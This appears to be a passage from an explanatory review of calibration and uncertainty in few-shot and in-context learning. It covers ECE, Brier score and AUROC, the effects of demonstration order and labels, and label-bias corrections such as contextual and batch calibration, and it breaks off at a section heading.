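# Uncertainty in few-shot and in-context learning: calibration, conformal prediction and the choice of demonstrations

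## Learning from a few examples and measuring uncertainty

Few-shot learning means adapting a trained machine-learning model to a new task using a handful of labelled examples. A language model can receive the examples in its prompt, and an image model can use them to fit a small classifier on top of the features it already computes. Both methods give a probability for each possible answer. Uncertainty quantification is the study of whether these probabilities match how often the answers are right, and whether they help identify the wrong ones. Both are harder to judge with few examples, because the same labels are needed to teach the task and are often the only evidence of how well the model has learned it.

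### Examples in the prompt

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a short prompt that turns such a model into a judge of film reviews:

> Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
> Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
> Input: Amazing. Sentiment:

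The first two lines are demonstrations, each an input with its label. The last line ends where its label would go, so the next token is the answer. Dividing the model's probabilities for "Positive" and "Negative" by their sum gives the label probabilities. If "Positive" has probability 0.45 and "Negative" 0.15, with the other 0.40 spread over words that are not labels, the label probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

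Calculating the probability of a label is harder when the label has several tokens. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) arrange the labels in a tree and multiply probabilities along each branch. For a bank's label "card_in_transit", they take the probability of "card", then that of "_in" after "card", and so on. At each fork they count only tokens that continue a valid label, so the label probabilities add up to one however many labels there are.

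This procedure needs token probabilities, which many closed models provide only in part or not at all, as Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*. A user can instead sample many answers and count how often each one appears, or ask the model to state its confidence in words. The survey cites some studies that favour stated confidence and others that favour token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, therefore ask evaluators to say which signal they tested.

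In-context learning adapts a model through demonstrations in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the name in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, the usual method until then, changes them by training on thousands of labelled examples or more. A k-shot prompt contains k demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. GPT-3's prompt could hold 10 to 100 demonstrations in most tasks. Its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training.

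### Fitting a classifier to a few images

Demonstrations can contain images if the model accepts them. The older route for image classification starts from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training on 400 million captioned images taught them to give matching pairs similar lists of numbers (embeddings). To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with that of a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class name, and turns the similarities s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

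pⱼ = exp(sⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / T)

The temperature T is learned during training. A low T turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. At T = 0.01, similarities of 0.28 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" become probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

The method so far uses no labelled images. Few-shot adaptation adds some. It freezes both encoders and fits a small set of weights, typically one vector per class that replaces the class name's embedding in the formula. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, write the usual objective as a sum of two terms. One rewards fitting the labelled images, and the other penalises each class vector for differing from its text embedding. They count shots per class, as is usual in vision research, so a 4-shot classifier for ten classes has forty labelled images, whereas a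 4-shot prompt has four demonstrations in total.

The penalty makes sense because a class name is itself evidence. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP with no labelled images matched, on average, a linear classifier fitted to four images per class on the same features. The average hides a wide spread, from less than one image per class on some datasets to an estimated 184 on another. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, put this into a formula. If the images of a class scatter around an unknown centre, and the embedding of the class name is a noisy pointer to the same centre, the best estimate of the centre from n images is

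(n × average image + κ × class name) / (n + κ)

where κ is the variance of the images divided by the variance of the pointer. The name counts as κ extra images. With κ = 4 it carries half the weight beside four images and a fifth beside sixteen.

Their own method is a logistic regression built on this idea. Using a newer frozen encoder, PE-Core-L, it averaged 87.1% accuracy over eleven datasets with one image per class and 91.4% with sixteen, compared with 83.8% for the encoder given only class names. More elaborate published methods were not materially better on the same features, so most of the recent progress seems to come from better encoders. The order of the images does not affect the loss of a fitted classifier, because the loss is a sum over images. A language model, however, reads its demonstrations from left to right and may answer differently when someone rearranges them, so their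 order can add to the uncertainty of its answers.

### Confidence, entropy and calibration

The confidence of a prediction is the probability of the top label, 0.75 in the film example. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. The maximum for two labels is 1 bit, and the film example has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Confidence determines entropy when there are two labels, but not when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have 1.37 bits, although the confidence is 0.6 in both cases.

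Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, in which a model is calibrated if, for every value p, predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a population of predictions, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also states a stricter version that covers the entire distribution. For example, when the model assigns three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second label must be correct 30% of the time. Most experiments on prompted models test only the top label.

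The prompting literature uses "calibration" in a second sense. The "contextual calibration" method of Zhao and colleagues aims to raise accuracy by removing a prompt's built-in bias toward some labels. They distinguish this goal from statistical calibration in a footnote.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

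ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Suppose a model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.9, of which seven are right, and ten at confidence 0.6, of which six are right. The model is overconfident only at 0.9, where its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2. The gap at 0.6 is zero, so the expected calibration error is ECE = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

ECE depends on how predictions are binned. If eight of the ten answers at 0.6 had been right, each bin would have a gap of 0.2 and the ECE would be 0.20. With all twenty predictions in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75 and the ECE would be zero. Small samples also make ECE less reliable. A perfectly calibrated model would still get seven or fewer of ten answers right at 0.9 about 7% of the time, and because ECE adds up absolute gaps, chance deviations never cancel across bins. Several recent papers, including one by Dhar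 and colleagues, use a smoothed version without hard bin edges.

In their measurements, with randomly chosen demonstrations and no correction, the ECE averaged over eight classification tasks was 0.257 for Phi-4-mini-instruct, 0.209 for Gemma-4-E4B-IT and 0.102 for Qwen-3.5-9B. Figures for the largest models are scarcer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

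The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the twenty-prediction example, the squared error at 0.9 confidence is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6 confidence, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The mean over all twenty predictions is 0.245. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the reported probabilities are the true ones. Dhar and colleagues use another common variant that sums squared errors over all labels. With two labels, this variant gives double the value, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

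### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration does not guarantee that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. That property is discrimination, and its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect ranking. Ties need a rule, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the standard one, which counts them as half:

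AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Here C⁺ is the confidence of a right answer and C⁻ that of a wrong one. Of the twenty predictions, 13 are right and 7 are wrong, which gives 91 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and the same confidence in 45. Ties count as half, so the result is (28 + 22.5) / 91 ≈ 0.55, slightly better than chance. If ties counted as zero, the result would be 0.31, which would look worse than chance.

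Changing only the confidences, and leaving the same 13 answers right, shows how far the measures can come apart:

| Confidences on the twenty answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 in place of 0.9, 0.6 unchanged | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 on every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on every right answer, 0.85 on every wrong one | 0.33 | 0.2545 | 1 |

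A model that reports its average accuracy of 0.65 as its confidence in every answer is calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that this approach can reduce expected calibration error (ECE) to zero while discarding all information about individual cases. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under every earlier calibration measure, always predicting the base rate can score better than reporting the true probabilities. Temperature scaling had a similar effect in experiments described in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025). Most fitted temperatures were between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions towards the average accuracy. ECE fell, but right and wrong answers were no easier to tell apart.

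The last row of the table shows the reverse case. A user who discards every answer with confidence below 0.9 keeps all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, but 0.85 is far too high a confidence for answers that are all wrong. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) illustrates this with three answers whose confidences are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, where only the last answer is wrong. Their AUROC is 1, and dividing all three confidences by ten would not change it.

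AUROC depends only on how predictions are ranked by confidence, so any adjustment that preserves the ranking leaves it unchanged. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* counts temperature scaling, which recomputes the probabilities with a different temperature, among such adjustments. That holds for two labels but can fail for more. For example, suppose one prediction has probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another has 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Halving the temperature raises the first prediction's confidence from 0.6 to 0.69 and the second's from 0.58 to 0.79, which reverses their order.

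The Brier score depends on both properties, so it differs between the second and third rows of the table, though only by 0.0025. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed systems. That seems right where someone must weigh how serious an error would be against how likely it is. But a clinic that has the capacity to recheck a tenth of its cases needs only the ranking to choose them.

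Confidence scores may also rank right answers above wrong ones partly because they identify easy questions. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared successive training versions of the same models, each answering trivia questions after five fixed demonstrations. For Marin 8B, confidence taken from the model's own answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.886 on one question set, almost equal to the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the same versions being tested. The figures were 0.760 and 0.825 on questions that one version got right and another got wrong, so part of the good overall score came from recognising questions that are easy for every version.

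### What one number leaves out

A score measured on past cases applies to new ones only if the two sets of cases are alike in some specific sense. The most common such condition is exchangeability, which means that the data's joint probability distribution stays the same however the items are ordered. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Conformal prediction, which returns sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate, assumes exchangeability.

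Even a well-calibrated confidence doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.5 for the review "It was exactly what I expected." Human readers would also disagree about this review, and more demonstrations would not settle it. The model could also arrive at 0.5 for "Wonderful acting in a terrible film," but for a different reason. The two demonstrations in the prompt, one about acting and one about a film, leave open which of them the label should judge. The review is plainly positive if the label judges the acting and plainly negative if it judges the film, so a model that gives the two rules equal weight averages two firm, opposite answers to 0.5. Ambiguity in the review itself is aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance of the rule is epistemic uncertainty. Standard calibration measures treat them alike, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense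 point out, although a third demonstration could show which rule applies but would not make the first review less ambiguous.

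## How the choice, order and labels of demonstrations bias predictions

A demonstration can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the rule it illustrates. Zhao and colleagues found this when they gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 a prompt containing two film reviews, one negative and one positive. The model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly when the negative review came first, but only 51.3%, about the same as guessing, when the positive review came first.

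Both prompts contain the same information about the task, so an order-invariant model, whose predictions do not depend on the order of the demonstrations, would give the same answer after either. Order invariance is a property of a model and differs from exchangeability, which is a property of data. Two reviews drawn at random are exchangeable even if the model's predictions depend on their order. The order is usually arbitrary, so a user who tries only one cannot tell from the resulting probability whether another order would have changed it substantially.

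### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and ran GPT-3 2.7B with all 24 orders of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Order mattered as much as the choice of demonstrations, and sometimes more. They traced the instability to three biases.

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to predict the label that appears most often in the prompt. It explains why adding a first demonstration can reduce accuracy. On DBPedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the only label in the prompt. The bias also affects free-text answers. In a test of factual recall with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the prompt,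 although the correct answer was in the prompt in only 24.7% of cases.

Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt and can outweigh the influence of the label that most demonstrations share. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model classified nearly 90% of a balanced test set as negative. In the factual-recall test, the model repeated the first answer in the prompt 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth answer 16.1 points too often.

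Common-token bias comes from the training text and occurs even without demonstrations. GPT-3 tends to predict label names that are common on the web. On DBPedia, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", though the dataset has equal numbers of each.

All three biases tend to shift the probabilities for every input in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability above 0.5 for many negative reviews. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68, accuracy on that prompt rose to 94%. The model had therefore ranked the reviews well, and most of its errors came from the threshold. Corrections for label bias rely on this usually being the case.

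### The same examples in different orders

An order of demonstrations that works well for one model can work badly for another, which makes it hard to find a general rule for choosing orders. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four SST-2 reviews, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with between 0.1 and 175 billion weights. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the orders' scores was 0.05, so the best order for one model barely helps predict the best order for the other. Patterns of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, did not transfer between models either.

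Under bad orders, the model gave nearly all inputs the same label. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues used this to choose an order without extra labelled data. The model first generates new example inputs from the prompts. It then classifies these inputs once under each order, and the user keeps the orders whose predicted labels have the highest entropy. An order under which the model calls 90 of 100 inputs positive has an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. On SST-2, keeping the top four orders raised the average accuracy of the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 74.5% to 84.8%. The four orders that were best on labelled validation data gave 88.9%. The method assumes that the true labels are roughly balanced. If 90% of the reviews were positive, it would reject the orders under which the model predicted that proportion.

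Larger models had more stable accuracy on only some tasks. The standard deviation of the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy was 0.6 points on SST-2, but 7.3 points on classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

Newer models are less sensitive, at least on average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the effects of order and selection separately on fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and on GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. They drew ten sets of demonstrations per task and gave each a default order, by label and then alphabetically. They then applied the same ten permutations to every set. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across permutations of one set, averaged over sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across sets under one permutation, averaged over permutations. The overall averages were 1.97 points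 for order and 2.25 for selection. Some of the models show how much the balance varies:

| Model | Spread from order (points) | Spread from selection (points) | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

GPT-5 nano is the only model in the study for which order clearly mattered more than selection, although order produced a larger absolute spread for several others. Selection mattered 46% more than order on mathematics problems, where models write out an answer, and 9% more on classification tasks.

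A spread of two points is small compared with the 10.2 points that Zhao and colleagues reported for GPT-3 2.7B on SST-2 with four demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the newer prompts contained 8 to 28 demonstrations and the tasks were different. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues had found that longer prompts did not reliably reduce the spread in GPT-2, so better models probably account for part of the improvement. Some of the remaining two points may also be chance. If two orders were equally accurate in the long run, but exactly one of them gave the right answer on a tenth of the questions, their scores on a test of 500 questions, the size used here, would typically differ by about 1.4 points. Li and colleagues did not test any of the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

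They also searched for good orders by scoring up to 128 of them on labelled development data. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 development examples were sufficient. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another set. The search works, but someone with 250 spare labelled examples is no longer in the few-shot setting and could use them for other things, such as adding demonstrations or checking the model's calibration.

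### Whether the labels have to be right

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that labels hardly mattered, although an ideal learner should depend heavily on labels and not on order. They took prompts with 16 demonstrations and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. They tested six models, from a 774-million-weight GPT-2 to GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, and scored each model with two methods. The direct method uses the probability of each label given the input, and the channel method uses the probability of the input given each label. Across the twelve combinations of model and method, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts with no demonstrations.

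Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Under the direct method, replacing the task's label names with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. They concluded that demonstrations mostly convey the kind of input text, the possible labels and the answer format, and that the model recovers the link between input and label from its training. On the question that Brown and colleagues left open, this would mean that the model recognises the task from the prompt rather than learning it there.

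One objection is that averages over many datasets conceal large effects on some of them. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reran the experiment on 17 classification datasets with different but equally reasonable settings. With the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels was as large as 80 points on a hate-speech dataset. The paper measures sensitivity as the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. The average slope was about 0.31, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points on average. Random labels on a two-label task are wrong half the time, which would lower accuracy by roughly 15 points. Slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The low slopes tended to come from tasks on which the model was barely better than guessing even with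 correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

The same paper proposes a second measure, the share of the benefit of demonstrations that depends on their labels being right:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

If a model scores 80% with correct labels, 75% with random ones and 60% with no demonstrations, the pairing of inputs with labels accounts for 5 of the 20 points gained, a ratio of 0.25. The rest of the gain comes from everything else in the demonstrations.

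In a second reply, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) pointed out that accuracy depends only on which label is ranked first, while wrong labels may change the probabilities before they change that ranking. They randomised the labels for LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and measured the average log-likelihood, which is the mean logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For LLaMA-2 70B it fell on all nine tasks. The drop on SST-2 was 0.51, which in natural logarithms means that the geometric mean probability of the correct label fell to 60% of its previous value. Among the Falcon models on the same task, only the 40-billion-weight version lost much accuracy, but entropy rose when the labels were random. Lower confidence is a sensible response to noisy evidence, but these measures do not test whether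 it matched the new accuracy.

Kossen and colleagues offer several reasons why Min and colleagues found that labels had so little effect. Min and colleagues measured only accuracy and similar scores, stopped at 16 demonstrations although the effect grows with more, and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. To show that models can learn a label rule from the prompt alone, Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of them, which no training set could contain, and asked models who had written each one. LLaMA-2 models identified the author significantly more often than chance. When the rule changed partway through a prompt, however, the models gave more weight to the demonstrations nearest the test input, which resembles the recency bias of GPT-3.

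Consistently reversed labels can show whether a model follows its demonstrations, which random labels cannot do because they contain no rule. For this reason, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped every label in the demonstrations of two-label tasks, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative", and scored the predictions against the correct labels. A model that ignored the flip would keep its accuracy, while one that usually scores 90% and followed the flip perfectly would drop to 10%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the demonstrations. The GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, as if the prompt had cancelled what they had learned about the words without replacing it.

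Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning strengthens both learning from the prompt and reliance on the ordinary meaning of labels, but the second more than the first. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while that of the instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below chance. With meaningless labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", the tuned models did better than the originals.

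Small open models still behaved this way in 2025. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 with eight correctly labelled demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so it followed the reversed rule on about half the reviews and the usual meaning of the words on the other half. Krishna Kumar interprets this as a limit on what prompts can do to small models. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the loss grew from 5 to 10 points with one flipped demonstration to over 40 with eight, the most tested. Wei and colleagues had used 32 demonstrations for a two-label task, and longer prompts might have pushed the small model well below 50%.

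Together, the replies limit the finding of Min and colleagues to particular models, tasks and measures. Labels influence predictions, more strongly in larger models and with longer prompts, and they can change confidence with little effect on accuracy. A mislabeled demonstration is therefore likely to harm predictions more when the model follows its prompt well.

### Removing a prompt's preference for a label

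Label-bias correction estimates how strongly a prompt biases predictions towards each label regardless of the input, then removes that bias. Prompting researchers call this "calibration", a term borrowed from measuring instruments, as in setting an empty scale to zero before weighing.

Suppose the prompt multiplies the model's score for label j by a factor bⱼ that is the same for every input. The label probabilities for an input x are then

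pⱼ(x) ∝ bⱼ · sⱼ(x)

where sⱼ(x) is the support that x itself gives to label j. An input that supports all labels equally would have probabilities proportional to the factors bⱼ alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore put a content-free input, such as "N/A", in the place of the test input and record the label probabilities, pⱼ(cf). Dividing by them cancels the factors:

qⱼ(x) = [pⱼ(x) / pⱼ(cf)] / Σₖ [pₖ(x) / pₖ(cf)]

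This is contextual calibration. Zhao and colleagues choose the label with the largest result after the division, without normalizing. The sum in the denominator makes the corrected values add up to one but does not change which label is chosen.

For example, suppose a prompt gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for "Positive", and a test review gets 0.6:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | 0.7 | 0.3 |
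| Test review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Test review ÷ content-free input | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| Divided by their sum, 2.190 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the answer from positive to negative because the model gave "Positive" more than half the probability for the review, but less than it gave for a content-free input. With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the threshold from 0.5 to the content-free probability, here 0.7. This estimates, without labelled data, the kind of threshold that Zhao and colleagues found at 0.68.

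In their experiments, they averaged the probabilities for three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and the marker that some models use for a masked word. The correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on AG News, which has four categories of news article, from 43.9% to 73.9% with no demonstrations. With four demonstrations, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and its standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. The correction did not help where the model was already accurate. On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.3%. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also found that the correction made GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX less sensitive to wrong labels and generally more accurate.

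The method assumes that the content-free input is neutral. In a test on SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the content-free input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man.", so the choice matters even among phrases that look equally empty. The method also assumes that a neutral input should get equal probabilities for each label. But if 70% of the reviews a system receives are positive, a 0.7 probability of "positive" is a sound guess for an empty review, and correcting it to 0.5 discards information about the task.

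The correction also applies the same factors to every input, so it can undo a general shift but not a change in which inputs are easy for the model. This may be why results on the order of demonstrations are mixed. The correction reduced the spread of accuracy in most of the cases Zhao and colleagues tested. When Lu, Bartolo and colleagues applied it to every order of two-demonstration prompts on the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy was much higher but still varied widely between orders.

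### Estimating the preference from real inputs

Other methods use real text instead of a neutral phrase. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) estimates the bias from a batch of the inputs to be classified. As Dhar and colleagues describe it, the method averages the model's log scores for each label over the batch and subtracts these averages from each input's log scores. Suppose a batch has two reviews, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 for "Positive". Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and averaging the logarithms gives odds of 2 to 1. A review with a probability of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 2 gives odds of 0.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.43, so the answer changes here too.

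The procedure needs no labels and almost no extra computation. Zhou and colleagues reported better results than earlier corrections on more than ten language and image tasks, with Google's PaLM 2 models and with CLIP. But the average over a batch reflects both bias from the prompt and the true mix of labels in the batch. If nine of ten reviews are positive, even a perfect model will have a high average for "Positive", and the correction will treat part of it as bias. The procedure also needs a batch of inputs, which is a problem for a system that answers one request at a time.

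Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, estimate the bias from the demonstrations. They start from another bias, which comes from the demonstrations' subject matter. They built several prompts for GPT-J from news articles, with the same balanced labels in the same order, but chose articles with a business flavour for one prompt and a technology flavour for another. On a test set with equal numbers of world, sports, business and technology articles, the average probability of "business" was 0.34 with the business-flavoured prompt and 0.27 with the technology-flavoured one. The average probability of "technology" was 0.19 with the business-flavoured prompt and 0.28 with the technology-flavoured one. Counting or reordering labels would not reveal this bias, since the labels were the same in both prompts.

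Their method, in-context calibration, works in four steps:

1. Take one demonstration out of the prompt, put its text in the place of the test input, and record the label probabilities given the remaining demonstrations.
2. Shuffle the words of that text and record the probabilities again. The shuffled text keeps the associations of single words but has lost its meaning as a sentence.
3. Do the same for every demonstration, and average all the results, with a weight λ on the intact texts and 1 − λ on the shuffled ones.
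4. Divide the label probabilities of the real test input by these averages and choose the largest result.

With eight demonstrations, the method takes 16 extra predictions for each new prompt. Jang and colleagues scored it by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, however rare. Averaged over 27 datasets, it raised GPT-J's score from 0.48 to 0.60 with λ = 0.5. Using "N/A" in place of the shuffled text gave only 0.49. When the labels were arbitrary numbers whose meaning the model had to learn from the prompt, the method raised the score from 0.40 to 0.49.

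How the demonstrations were chosen matters for all three methods. Dhar and colleagues observe that such methods are meant for demonstrations drawn at random. A random draw may contain five positive reviews and three negative ones, and the resulting tilt has nothing to do with the test input. Many systems instead retrieve demonstrations that resemble the test input. If seven of the eight reviews most similar to a new one are negative, the new one is probably negative too, so a tilt towards "Negative" is evidence about its label. The model will show the same tilt on "N/A" or the held-out demonstrations, and dividing by it removes support for the correct label. Batch calibration has a different problem. Each test input now has its own prompt, so an average over the batch may not describe the bias of any one prompt.

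Even when the demonstrations are drawn at random, in-context calibration also needs them to represent the labels of the task, because the method treats the average prediction on them as the bias. This is hard to achieve with few demonstrations and many labels.

### Corrected answers and calibrated confidence

Label-bias corrections change a model's confidences without checking whether they match its accuracy. Some use a content-free input, which has no correct answer, and others use a batch of unlabeled test inputs. In-context calibration uses demonstrations with known labels, but doesn't compare its held-out predictions with those labels.

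Correcting for label bias can greatly improve accuracy while barely improving calibration. Suppose, as before, that the model gives a content-free input a probability of 0.7 for "Positive". Half the reviews in a test set are negative, and the model gives each of them 0.6 for "Positive". The other half are positive and get 0.8. Without correction, the model labels every review positive and is right half the time. It is overconfident on the negative reviews, where its confidence is 0.6 but every answer is wrong. On the positive reviews its confidence is 0.8 and every answer is right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.40. After correction, the model gives the negative reviews 0.61 for "Negative" and the positive ones 0.63 for "Positive". Accuracy rises to 100%, but ECE falls only to 0.38 because the model is now underconfident on every review.

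Dhar and colleagues tested in-context calibration on real tasks as a baseline for CalibFormer, their small network that predicts whether a language model's answer is right. They used Phi-4-mini-instruct with randomly chosen demonstrations on eight classification tasks. The correction made both calibration and accuracy worse, with average ECE rising from 25.7% to 27.8% and accuracy falling from 59.0% to 56.2%. Phi-4-mini was already overconfident, so the 2.8-point drop in accuracy is enough to account for the 2.1-point rise in ECE without any increase in confidence.

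Results on single tasks fit this reading for the most part:

| Task | Number of labels | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting counterfactual statements in product reviews | 2 | 78.0% → 69.6% | 15.3% → 20.6% |
| Recognising what a user wants from an assistant | 60 | 58.5% → 51.1% | 21.2% → 28.9% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 2 | 72.6% → 72.7% | 19.9% → 20.0% |
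| Sorting harmful prompts | 15 | 26.4% → 31.1% | 46.5% → 43.0% |

On seven of the eight tasks, ECE fell where the correction raised accuracy, rose where it lowered accuracy, and did not change where accuracy stayed the same. On the eighth, a test of when a model should call an external tool, accuracy and ECE both fell slightly.

The difference between these results and the gains that Jang and colleagues reported is hard to explain fully. Dhar and colleagues left out the shuffled texts, but in the original experiments with GPT-J this lowered macro-F1 by only 0.02. Dhar and colleagues suggest that the correction does harm when the demonstrations are not representative. On the 60-label task, most labels appear nowhere in the prompt, so the average prediction on the demonstrations is a poor guide to the model's bias toward each of them. That cannot explain the drop of more than eight points in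 accuracy on the two-label task in the first row. Dhar and colleagues ran the method on only one model, because it was expensive and had brought no gains in small pilots. Their results show that correcting for label bias can make confidence less reliable, but not how often this happens with other models.

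## How calibration changes with the number and selection of demonstrations

More demonstrations usually raise accuracy, but they can also make calibration worse. Calibration depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and demonstrations can change both. If extra demonstrations raise accuracy from 60% to 70% and average confidence from 70% to 90%, the model makes fewer errors, but its overconfidence grows from 10 to 20 percentage points.

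### From no demonstrations to eight

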